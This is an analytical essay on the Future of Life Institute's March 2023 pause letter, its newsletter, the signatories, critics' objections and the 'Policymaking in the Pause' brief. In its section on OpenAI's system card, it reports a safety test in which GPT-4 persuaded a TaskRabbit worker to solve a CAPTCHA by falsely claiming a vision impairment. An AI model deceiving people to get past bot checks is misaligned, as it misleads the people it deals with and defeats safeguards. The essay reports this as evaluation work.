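# The Future of Life Institute newsletter and the six-month AI pause letter, March to July 2023

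## What the letter asked for and how the newsletter made the case

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. In its podcast description, FLI lists its subjects as artificial intelligence, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. It makes grants, educates the public and advocates at the United Nations, in the US government and in European Union institutions. In March 2023 FLI published "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" (the pause letter), asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It then used its monthly newsletter to make the case to subscribers and, in later issues, to report how people had responded.

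OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March, and Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the launch the same day. The letter is dated 22 March, but the press took it up about a week later. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March.

Most issues of the newsletter take five or six minutes to read. After a lead item come policy news, updates from FLI, a piece of new research with a note on "Why this matters", a reading list and "Hindsight is 20/20", a historical episode with a moral for the present. AI was only one subject among several. The issue before the letter, Future of Life Institute's *Progress on Autonomous Weapons!* (2023), went to more than 24,000 subscribers and led with a conference on weapons. The next five were:

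- 31 March: Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, presented the pause letter to more than 25,000 subscribers.
- April: Jones (2023), in *Don’t Look Up!*, reported the letter's early impact to more than 27,000. FLI's website dates this issue 31 March as well, which must be a slip, since Jones links to a policy brief that FLI published on 12 April.
- 31 May: Jones (2023), in *Progress on the EU AI Act!*, led with the European Union's draft AI law.
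- 5 July (the June issue): Future of Life Institute's *Our Most Realistic Nuclear War Simulation Yet* (2023) went to more than 28,000.
- 1 August (the July issue, dated from FLI's newsletter archive): Future of Life Institute's *Hollywood Talks AI* went to more than 29,000.

### What FLI asked for

The pause letter is about two pages long. Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023. They consulted AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. The other signatories did not help draft the letter and learned of it when FLI asked them to sign.

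In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the demands are these:

- All AI laboratories should immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months. Other AI research could go on.
- The pause should be "public and verifiable" and should include all key actors.
- If the laboratories cannot arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.
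- During the pause, laboratories and independent experts should write and adopt shared safety protocols, with outside experts to audit and oversee them. Any system that follows the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".
- In parallel, developers should work with policymakers to speed up governance of AI.

For that last task FLI set a minimum of seven measures:

1. capable new regulators dedicated to AI;
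2. oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power;
3. provenance and watermarking systems, so that people can tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models;
4. a robust system of auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
6. public funding for technical safety research;
7. well-resourced institutions to handle the economic and political disruption, especially to democracy.

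The safety standard is very demanding, since "beyond a reasonable doubt" is the test for a criminal conviction. FLI claimed "ample legal precedent" for it in a footnote, but its example was the OECD's AI principles, which set the much weaker test that systems should not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". Cars, for example, meet that test without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt. FLI also set a minimum length for the pause but no rule for ending it. The closest it came was a general principle that developers should build powerful systems only when "we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks, and it did not specify who has to be confident.

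FLI based part of its case on a statement by OpenAI. The company had written that it may at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of compute (the computing power used in training). "That point is now," FLI replied. FLI was asking for a stop, which went further than the slower growth OpenAI had described.

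FLI presented the rest of its justification as four questions. It asked whether people should let machines fill public channels of information with propaganda and falsehood, whether they should automate every job, even the satisfying ones, and whether they should build nonhuman minds that could one day outsmart and replace humanity. The last question was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" FLI added that unelected technology leaders must not make these decisions.

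### The argument in the March issue

Akhil first wrote that AI systems are scaling rapidly and that the largest increasingly surpass people across many domains, then listed the harms: bias and discrimination, disinformation, autonomous weapons, theft of intellectual property, and damage to labour markets and the environment. Developers are meanwhile training still stronger models on more data and compute. Many of them openly aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FLI defines as AI that can compete with the best humans at almost any task, "even as they cut ethics and safety staff". Nobody can be certain how close they are to AGI, but no single company can forecast what extremely powerful systems would mean for society. The key message, as Akhil called it, was therefore "Our societies need time to adapt." People could use the pause to design institutions, monitor hardware, learn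 to audit algorithms and set safety standards.

Akhil gave no source for the claim about staff. A month later, Jones pointed readers to a *Financial Times* report that many big technology firms were cutting AI ethics teams while speeding up the release of language models. The report supports part of the claim, but it concerns ethics staff at large technology firms, not safety staff at the laboratories that aim to build AGI.

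A bigger problem with citing the harms is that a halt to training beyond GPT-4 would leave GPT-4 and weaker systems on the market, as FLI confirmed in its FAQ. Those systems are behind the bias and disinformation that people already face. At most, the pause would have kept such harms from growing while regulators caught up. The point about forecasting bears more directly on the pause and does not depend on when AGI arrives. But it needs a further premise, since nobody can forecast the effects of most new technologies, and they are not halted for that reason alone. The chance of effects too large to reverse would set AI apart, and FLI had supplied that premise in the letter, with its questions about nonhuman minds and loss of control.

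Akhil left those questions out. Most of the harms that Akhil put near the top (bias, weapons, intellectual property, the environment) do not appear in the body of the letter. A likely reason for the change is that FLI was already answering critics. Its FAQ, published on the same day as the March issue, has an entry on whether FLI cares about present harms, with a very similar list. Lack of space doesn't explain the change, because CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the letter in a few lines of its own newsletter and still quoted the phrase about losing control of civilisation.

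Akhil also dropped the conditions that the pause be verifiable and that governments step in if it fails. FLI believed that the leading laboratories would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and it argued that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. But a laboratory can rely on such a commitment only if it can check that its rivals have stopped, or if a government will make them stop. A subscriber who read only the newsletter would have seen only a voluntary request with no means of enforcement.

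The newsletter version is stricter than the letter in one respect. Akhil presented all seven governance measures, in six bullet points, as things to put in place before laboratories train larger models, whereas in the letter they run in parallel with the pause. The difference is large because FLI conceded in the FAQ that the measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". On Akhil's wording, the pause would last until governments had built a new regulatory system, which could take years.

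### OpenAI's system card as evidence

The March issue's research item was about a document from OpenAI itself. A system card is a developer's public account of a system's risks and of what the developer has done about them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which forms the last part of OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), draws on tests by more than 50 outside experts and lists 12 areas of risk. (Akhil counted 11.)

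Akhil's summary follows the card closely on disinformation, where OpenAI found that GPT-4 "can rival human propagandists in many domains", especially when working with a human editor. It follows the card less closely elsewhere. OpenAI used "proliferation" for the spread of weapons, but Akhil used it for the leak of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, over BitTorrent. Akhil also told subscribers that a drug-discovery model had generated over 40,000 "pathogens", including the nerve agent VX, in roughly six hours. The experiment did happen, but VX is a chemical. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes the output as 40,000 substances, some of them known chemical weapons and many of them new and potentially toxic molecules. These were computer designs generated by a specialised chemistry program called MegaSyn. In OpenAI's own tests,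 GPT-4 cut some weapons-related research by several hours and could rework some known compounds, but the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances.

On racing between developers, the card contained better evidence for FLI's case than Akhil used. OpenAI was particularly concerned that "racing dynamics" could lower safety standards and speed up AI development, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launch. It also asked forecasters with strong track records what would make the problem better or worse, and they expected that delaying GPT-4's release by another six months would reduce acceleration. The March issue doesn't mention this forecast. It is limited support for the letter, because it concerned the release of one finished model, whereas FLI wanted to stop the training of new ones, and because OpenAI described its forecasting method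 as experimental.

Akhil also left out the tests most relevant to the question of control. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. In one task, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) by claiming to have a vision impairment. FLI did use that episode in its FAQ.

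Akhil concluded from the card that no single company can identify and mitigate all the harms of language models. OpenAI nearly conceded this when it wrote that its safeguards "are limited and remain brittle in some cases" and called for "anticipatory planning and governance". It released GPT-4 anyway, reasoning that developers learn about risks partly from deployment. The two organisations differed on this point. OpenAI's approach will find dangerous failures if they show up early and in mild form, but FLI's case is stronger if the first serious failure could be irreversible.

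### The physicists of 1945

Akhil chose two documents for "Hindsight is 20/20", both by scientists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime US programme that built the atomic bomb. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), dated 11 June, advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July and signed by Szilard and 69 others, made a similar plea. Akhil presented both as appeals not to use the bomb to force Japan's surrender, then asked how likely AI laboratories were to pause under commercial and geopolitical pressure, and whether anyone can "put the genie back into the bottle".

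The comparison is partly sound. In both cases, people with technical knowledge warned that a reckless first move would set off a race, and they wanted controls that outsiders could check. Franck and colleagues proposed rationing uranium ore or keeping accounts of every pound mined, and they wrote that "no paper agreement can be sufficient". FLI's plan to track large pools of computing power is similar because it would also control a technology through a scarce physical input. Oddly, this similarity depends on verification, which Akhil had left out when describing the pause.

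The comparison fails on the main point, because neither document contains a call to stop developing the technology. Franck and colleagues were writing about how to reveal the bomb. They preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, and accepted that the US might later use the bomb on Japan with international approval. If international control looked unlikely, they advised delaying even the demonstration so that the US could keep developing the weapon and widen its lead, which is close to the opposite of a pause. Szilard's request was also conditional. He asked that the US make no atomic attack unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused, a condition that Akhil's summary omits.

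It is also a discouraging precedent for a campaign to choose. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), an aide to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, falsely told Franck that Stimson was out of town, and Stimson may never have seen the report. President Truman did not see the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. The episode can serve as a warning against ignoring experts, but it offers little evidence that a pause can succeed.

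### The threshold and a better precedent

FLI offered a more hopeful precedent in its FAQ, the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA (the Asilomar AI Principles cited in the letter date from 2017). Because of possible hazards, scientists had halted experiments that combined DNA from different sources. At the conference, researchers and government experts prohibited some experiments and drew up rules for the rest, and according to FLI, great progress in biotechnology followed. This fits the pause letter far better than anything from 1945, since people stopped a line of research, wrote safety rules and started again. The comparison is weakest on the point Akhil had raised about the laboratories, because companies racing each other for customers have more to lose by stopping than academic biologists did. FLI responded to the fear of losing ground to other countries by saying that six months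 is too short for anyone to catch up. That is plausible for six months, but less so for a pause that waits on new regulators.

Any such pause also needs a measurable limit, and "more powerful than GPT-4" isn't one. FLI suggested that the pause could cover training runs above some threshold of total computation, which it said most researchers accept as a good proxy for a system's power, but it named no figure. A limit at GPT-4's level would have required OpenAI to disclose how much compute it had used, and Akhil had remarked that the company was withholding details about the model. FLI's wording also changed, from systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 in the letter to "models larger than GPT-4" in the FAQ. The two aren't equivalent, because a laboratory with better data or algorithms could build a more powerful system on the same compute and stay under the threshold.

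## The signatories, the press and the objections

FLI relied on well-known signatories to get people to consider the letter. Akhil named five in the March issue: Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Yuval Noah Harari, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell. Only Bengio and Russell are AI researchers, and FLI had consulted both on the draft. Wozniak co-founded Apple, Harari is a historian and Musk runs Tesla.

Akhil did not mention that Musk's foundation is a major donor to FLI. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported this on the day the March issue came out. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* put the foundation's 2021 contribution at about $4.2 million, which made it FLI's largest listed donor that year. Musk had also co-founded OpenAI and left on poor terms, so some people suspected the letter was an attempt to slow a competitor.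 FLI's president, Max Tegmark, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter and that "this is not about one company". That may well be true, but the newsletter should have told subscribers about the foundation's donations.

Some of the early signatures were fake. According to Gorrell, a journalist at Pirate Wires, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, topped the list before the press embargo ended, so Altman seemed to be asking his own company to stop. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's vice-president, replied that both signatures were fake and FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports fake signatures in the names of the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist.

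In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained that someone had shared the embargoed letter on social media, and that people had maliciously added false names before FLI was ready to publish. This explains the first fakes but not why Altman's name reappeared. FLI was evidently displaying names before anyone had checked them. It soon stopped adding names to the public list while its checks caught up, and it assured readers that the signatures at the top were genuine. Neither the March nor the April issue of the newsletter mentions the episode.

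### How many people signed

Published counts differ by tens of thousands:

- At the launch, FLI was displaying over 1,100 names when it froze the list, according to Gorrell.
- On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800 signatures, while Akhil claimed over 30,000. Vice also gave more than 30,000.
- In April, FLI claimed over 20,000 in its policy brief.
- In June, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, gave over 50,000.
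- In September, FLI was back to more than 30,000 in Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, repeated that figure six months later.
- On 23 February 2026, the letter's page showed 33,705 signatures, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki. By August 2026, the same page showed 31,810.

The gap on 31 March is the easiest to explain, because FLI kept collecting signatures while displaying only a few of them. Reuters cannot have been counting every signatory, since FLI claimed in its FAQ that day that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed.

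The drop from 30,000 to 20,000 within two weeks is harder to explain. Vetting could be the reason. FLI says its current checks include email confirmation, filters for spam and duplicates, and staff review, which could remove many names. In that case, Akhil was giving subscribers a count of raw submissions. But the policy brief may also have used an old or cautious number, and FLI didn't say how many names it rejected. Unverified submissions might also account for the 50,000. Later editing could plausibly explain the loss of 1,895 names during 2026, since FLI invites people to report signatures added in error, but FLI gives no explanation on the page. "More than 30,000" is the best-supported figure, though it depends on FLI's own checks.

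### What the early signatories wanted

A signature is also weaker evidence of support for a pause than it looks. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred who had public addresses, plus nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection. They sent 143 emails and got 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through one of two online forms.

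Almost none of these 37 signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought a pause was the wrong step. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected a pause, and he did not want OpenAI to stop its work. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears, though James Koppel thought that nobody could safely develop systems beyond GPT-4.

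They did agree that AI development was moving too fast. Some hoped the letter would give companies an excuse to be cautious, and others wanted to push regulators to act or to get the public's attention. The letter could achieve these aims even if no laboratory paused.

Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course and acknowledged its small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". FLI had mostly approached their respondents in person before the letter was published, and they may differ a lot from the thousands who signed online later. People with reservations may also have been more likely to reply. The study can't show what share of all signatories wanted a pause, but it shows that some prominent ones didn't. According to Vice, Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed and then tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. FLI accepted in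 its FAQ that not all signatories agreed with it "a hundred percent". Akhil, by contrast, wrote that more than 30,000 "concerned individuals" had joined FLI's call.

### The objection that six months is too little

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on the dangers of superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign. In TIME on 29 March, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none, but that FLI was understating the danger and "asking for too little to solve it".

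Yudkowsky thought FLI was wrong to focus on "human-competitive" systems. He argued that the critical point comes when AI gets smarter than people, and that a laboratory could pass it without noticing. Because nobody knows how to make such a system care about human life, he thought building one with current methods would most likely kill everyone. Engineers normally learn from failed attempts, but he believed nobody would survive this one. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take half that long.

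Yudkowsky therefore proposed an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would cap the compute allowed for any training run, lower the cap over time and track all graphics processors sold, since these chips are used for training. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later, Yudkowsky explained that he meant a conventional attack, which a nuclear-armed country might threaten to answer with nuclear weapons. He did not expect governments to adopt the plan.

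FLI never mentions Yudkowsky in its FAQ. It comes closest to answering him when it admits that the governance measures would take longer than six months and hopes that a pause would "help channel the political will" for them. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody had a plan for the steps after it. FLI's list of regulators, audits and liability rules does not include a method for making a superhuman system safe.

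The value of a six-month pause depends on whether developers can learn to control very powerful systems by practising on weaker ones. If they can, even a short pause to write safety protocols is worth having, but otherwise six months achieves almost nothing. Yudkowsky supported his pessimism in *TIME* mainly with analogies, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program, and a sceptical reader had little reason to accept "everyone dies" as the default. His objection still applies to FLI more than to most, because FLI had raised the risk of losing control of civilisation in the letter and then asked for only six months.

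### The objection about present harms

The first work FLI cited in the letter was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of ever-larger language models. On 31 March its four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, opposed the letter in the DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In its summary, they attributed the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

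The four supported some of FLI's measures, including watermarking. But they thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these measures and steered the debate towards imaginary digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they also linked FLI to longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives great weight to the far future, and were dismayed by how many computing professionals had signed.

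Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan set out the objection in more detail in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, jobs and safety were three of the main risks, and argued that it had picked the speculative version of each:

- FLI feared floods of propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan thought that spreading disinformation was harder than creating it, and worried more about people trusting false output. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41.
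- FLI asked about automating all jobs. They pointed to companies that used artists' work without payment, and to workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT.
- FLI asked about losing control of civilisation. They were more concerned that attackers could hack AI assistants to leak personal data or shut down systems, which needed no advance in the models.

They added that a pause would do nothing about models already in use, and that exaggerating what AI can do helps the companies that sell it. They also thought containment was a poor fit for a cheap technology. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product-safety and consumer-protection rules that vary with the application.

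FLI replied in its FAQ that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges" and listed its support for the EU's AI Act and for US action against misleading claims about AI. On hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about AGI but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. Tegmark told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

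FLI is right that a government can work on both. Its critics' claim was about attention, however, and AI Snake Oil offers little evidence that worry about the far future had diverted resources from present problems. The two sides' remedies also overlap, since FLI wanted audits, liability and watermarking. The laptop example is a weak objection to this particular letter. It shows that nobody can recall small models once they are public, but FLI wanted to limit training new models more powerful than GPT-4, which it said only "a very small pool of actors" could do.

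The critics have a stronger case about the citation, and FLI should have cited the paper for a different claim. Tegmark said, "If we cite someone, it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence." But the sentence is about the risks of AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence", a focus the cited authors rejected. Gebru complained that FLI was saying "the opposite of what we say", according to NDTV. Bender wrote, in a tweet quoted by Vice, that the harms "have never been about 'too powerful AI'".

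### The objection that a pause would do harm or could not work

LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacked the proposal in an online conversation on 7 April. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called the demand "a new wave of obscurantism". He was happy for governments to regulate products that reach the public, as they do with drugs and aircraft, but saw no point in regulating research, which produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He also argued that it was too early to design safety measures for human-level AI, comparing this to designing seat belts for a car that doesn't exist.

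Ng argued that a model better than GPT-4 would improve uses in education and healthcare, so stopping its development would hurt the people it could help. (VentureBeat's *Titans of AI industry Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun oppose call* attributes this remark to LeCun, but the transcript shows that Ng made it.) He did not believe that competing laboratories would slow down on request, and he thought a government ban would be "terrible innovation policy". He also rejected FLI's comparison with the 1975 Asilomar conference, saying that engineered viruses could realistically escape and infect people, whereas an AI that outwits billions of people was implausible for decades or longer.

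*Stop the AI Pause* (2023), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives a longer list of benefits that a pause would put at risk: early detection of strokes and cancers at the Cleveland Clinic, safer nuclear reactors and better climate forecasts. Its three authors, who had sat on a US Chamber of Commerce commission on AI, argued that existing law on civil rights, consumer protection and defective products could handle most problems as they arose, and that a pause would help China.

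FLI's main answer was that its request was narrow, since other AI research and existing products could continue. This is a good reply to the AEI post, which described the letter as a freeze on AI "deployment and research". A hospital, for example, could have kept using and improving a cancer-detection system during the pause. It is a weaker reply to Ng, who was talking about the same models that FLI wanted to stop.

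LeCun's distinction between research and products also partly supports FLI's position. Later in the conversation, he said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, and that governments may need to regulate such products if they endanger the public. On that view, protecting research is no reason to exempt GPT-4's successor. But he would wait until a small-scale release had caused real harm before acting, which has the same weakness as OpenAI's case for learning from deployment. Both men also relied on an April 2023 forecast that human-level AI was decades away, while FLI assumed that it might come sooner than many expected.

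The critics had the better case on feasibility, since rivals had little reason to trust the joint commitment that FLI hoped for. Most of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed did not expect a pause either. No one from OpenAI had signed when Vice reported on the letter. Altman later complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

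### What the newsletter told subscribers

Subscribers learned almost nothing about these arguments from the March and April issues. Akhil reported that the *Financial Times*, *Wired*, *The New York Times* and "a dozen others" had covered the letter. In April, Jones listed seven outlets under "AI safety goes mainstream" and wrote of "intense media coverage and debate", without explaining what the debate was about. Jones recommended a podcast interview with Tegmark for a longer discussion of the letter, and another item linked to interviews with three signatories.

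Timing partly excuses Akhil, though not Jones, who was writing in April. The "Stochastic Parrots" statement came out on the same day as the March issue, and LeCun and Ng spoke a week later. But Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) had appeared on 30 March, and FLI was already answering several of the objections in its FAQ.

Jones gave the lead research item to the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the social effects of AI, and praised its annual report for pointing lawmakers to existing tools and new solutions. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, had said in the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Jones passed on the institute's policy ideas but left out her criticism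 of the letter.

The June issue was more open about disagreement. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported on a Munk Debate, a public debate with an audience vote, over whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Tegmark and Bengio argued that it does, against LeCun and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. Support for FLI's side fell from 67% to 64%. FLI printed both figures, named its opponents and linked to the full recording, but did not summarise anyone's arguments. It also noted that the voting app had failed and that the organisers had polled the audience by email over the next 24 hours. The caveat suits FLI, but it is fair. If some people voted only once, the three-point drop could come from who replied rather than from anyone changing their mind. The motion was also about existential risk, so the result is weak evidence of how many people supported a pause.

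FLI was less careful with opinion polls. In the May issue, Jones wrote that surveys by YouGov America and Reuters/Ipsos had "confirmed" that most Americans were concerned about the risk that powerful AI poses to human societies. Further down, Jones cited a Reuters poll, probably the same one, as finding that 61% of Americans "think of AI as an existential risk". These claims differ, because someone can worry about what AI will do to jobs or elections without believing that it could end humanity. Jones gave neither the questions nor the sample sizes, so subscribers could not tell which claim the answers supported. A month earlier, Jones had at least described a survey of language-processing researchers as "small". Jones also did not report any poll on the pause itself, which would have been the most relevant evidence for FLI's campaign.

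## The seven recommendations in "Policymaking in the Pause"

On 12 April, FLI published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a separate 14-page policy brief for governments, which it revised a week later. The brief sets out what governments could do about AI "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call", so it doesn't depend on a pause, which even many signatories thought unlikely. It opens with supportive quotations from six people, including Emad Mostaque, who urges everyone to "take a pause for the good of everyone" despite the doubts he had tweeted.

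Subscribers heard little about any of this. In the April issue, Jones gave the brief a single sentence and a link, as the last item of FLI's own news. The sentence promises "concrete steps that regulators could take" but doesn't name one. There are seven:

1. mandatory third-party auditing and certification;
2. regulation of access to compute;
3. capable national AI agencies;
4. liability for harm that AI causes;
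5. measures to prevent and track leaks of AI models;
6. more funding for technical safety research;
7. standards for identifying and managing AI-generated content and recommendations.

The pause letter also listed seven governance measures, which differ slightly from the brief's recommendations. "Policymaking in the Pause" splits the letter's single item on tracing synthetic content and tracking leaked models into two. It also drops the letter's call for well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The introduction still warns that advanced AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, but the brief offers no remedy for this.

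### Audits, compute and a regulator

FLI wanted outside audits because developers often don't know what their systems can do. It is fairly obvious that a credit-scoring system might discriminate against some ethnic groups, but it is harder to foresee the dangers of a general-purpose AI system, which can do many distinct tasks, including some it was not specifically trained for. The US had only a voluntary risk framework, under which a company could "accept" the risks it created for society. FLI preferred the approach in the EU's draft AI Act, which would require developers of "high-risk" systems to show, in some cases to an independent assessor, that their systems meet set standards before release.

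FLI proposed compulsory independent assessment for any model that is general-purpose, trained with large amounts of compute, or intended for uses likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Accredited auditors would test the model for risks such as weaponisation and unethical behaviour. They would certify it only if the developer had addressed these risks appropriately and disclosed any that remained.

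Because of the "or", every general-purpose model would need a certificate, including a small one from a university group. The standard is much lower than the letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", because auditors could certify a model with "residual risks deemed tolerable". The lower standard is more realistic, but FLI repeated the stricter phrase in the introduction without reconciling the two, and it didn't specify who decides which risks are tolerable.

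The compute recommendation would apply before training starts. As in its FAQ, FLI treated compute as a proxy for a system's power. It added that governments can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because compute is measurable and the supply chain for advanced AI is highly centralised. To show how far ahead the largest models were, FLI used an estimate of GPT-4's training compute by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch, since OpenAI had not published a figure. By that estimate, GPT-4 used about eight times as much compute as the next model, Google's Minerva, and about 71 times as much as GPT-3.

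FLI proposed three controls:

- Organisations would get access to large amounts of specialised compute only after completing a comprehensive risk assessment, with a detailed plan for minimising harm.
- High-volume chip suppliers and cloud providers would have to check who their customers are. US export licences, introduced in 2022, applied only to certain destinations, and Chinese companies had avoided them by renting compute from cloud providers.
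- Governments would monitor data centres, and the chips' built-in software would alert regulators to any large training run that lacked authorisation.

FLI never specified how much compute counts as "large amounts". It had a reasonable excuse, since any figure from 2023 would soon be outdated, and FLI expected better chips and algorithms to reduce the compute that developers need. But without even a provisional figure, lawmakers could not tell whether the rule would cover a few companies or hundreds.

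The timing of the risk assessment is a bigger problem. A developer would have to complete it before training, yet FLI argued for audits on the grounds that these systems have "unexpected (and often unknown) emergent capabilities". An early assessment can cover security and emergency plans, but it can't establish what the finished model will be able to do. The audit would reveal more, but FLI would require it only before deployment, so a laboratory could use a dangerous model internally without a certificate. That is a serious gap in a scheme partly meant for systems that might pursue goals of their own.

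The national agencies would work out some of the missing details. For them, FLI adopted a 2021 blueprint by Anton Korinek, published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Korinek's agency would monitor progress in AI and set the threshold at which its oversight begins, such as a level of compute. It could demand impact assessments, audit effects on people's rights and wellbeing, and act on the risks it found. It would also publish general lessons for consumers, workers and other developers. FLI added a duty to keep a record of cases where AI has done harm, for example when police arrest the wrong person because of a faulty face match.

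"Policymaking in the Pause" does not make clear who would approve the compute risk assessment. It makes access to compute conditional only on the assessment's "completion", although the references to "unauthorized" training runs imply that somebody has to authorise them. The agency is the obvious candidate, but a government drafting a law would have to settle this, because the assessment would be mostly a formality if nobody could reject it.

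### Liability and leaks

FLI wanted strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to be used for critical functions, making them legally responsible for harm even if they had not been careless. If a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised another company's use of its system, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so an injured person could recover the full amount from either. FLI noted that new plug-ins that let ChatGPT order food and book travel make it harder to work out who is at fault.

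Strict liability suits this technology fairly well, because a victim would not have to prove what went wrong inside a model that its own developer doesn't understand. But FLI's explanation is muddled. It wrote that liability should impose a cost "for failing to exercise necessary diligence", which describes negligence, whereas under strict liability even a diligent developer pays. FLI also extended liability to harm to "communities, and society", but there is no obvious claimant when, for example, propaganda damages public debate.

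The recommendation on leaks is the weakest of the seven. Meta's LLaMA leaked in early March 2023, and Meta still didn't know who was responsible when FLI published the brief. FLI asked governments to require developers to watermark their AI models, either by inserting identifying information into a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) or by training it to respond in a recognisable way to specific triggers. FLI called this "effective protection" against theft because developers could take legal action against leakers they identified.

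A single watermark would only have shown that the leaked model was LLaMA, which nobody disputed. To find the leaker, Meta would have needed a different mark in each recipient's copy, which FLI didn't ask for. Individual marks might have deterred some people with authorised access, but they would have done less to deter a hacker who stole someone else's copy, and they wouldn't have helped Meta recall the files once strangers had downloaded them. FLI noted that companies' cyberdefences were often inadequate but didn't recommend a security standard, which would have been a more direct way to prevent leaks.

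### Research funding and AI-generated content

FLI contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate of only about 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide. According to a footnote, 100 is probably a lower bound. FLI asked for much more public money for work on making AI systems act on people's intentions and values, making them reliable in unexpected conditions, and making their reasoning understandable.

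"Policymaking in the Pause" recommended that at least 25% of the resources of any national AI laboratories go to technical safety projects. That share was its only funding figure, and it didn't name a sum. A US taskforce and a former British government adviser had called for such laboratories, but governments had not yet decided to build them, so the 25% share alone would not have guaranteed any funding.

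The last recommendation covers several loosely related measures. FLI wanted research and standards that would let a reasonable person tell whether online content is synthetic or altered, and more laws like California's, which requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The most original proposal addresses conflicts of interest that could arise if a chatbot quietly favoured a certain airline or a more profitable drug because its developer gains from the choice. FLI asked for clear disclosure of such conflicts at a minimum, and ideally for a legal duty to put the user's interests first.

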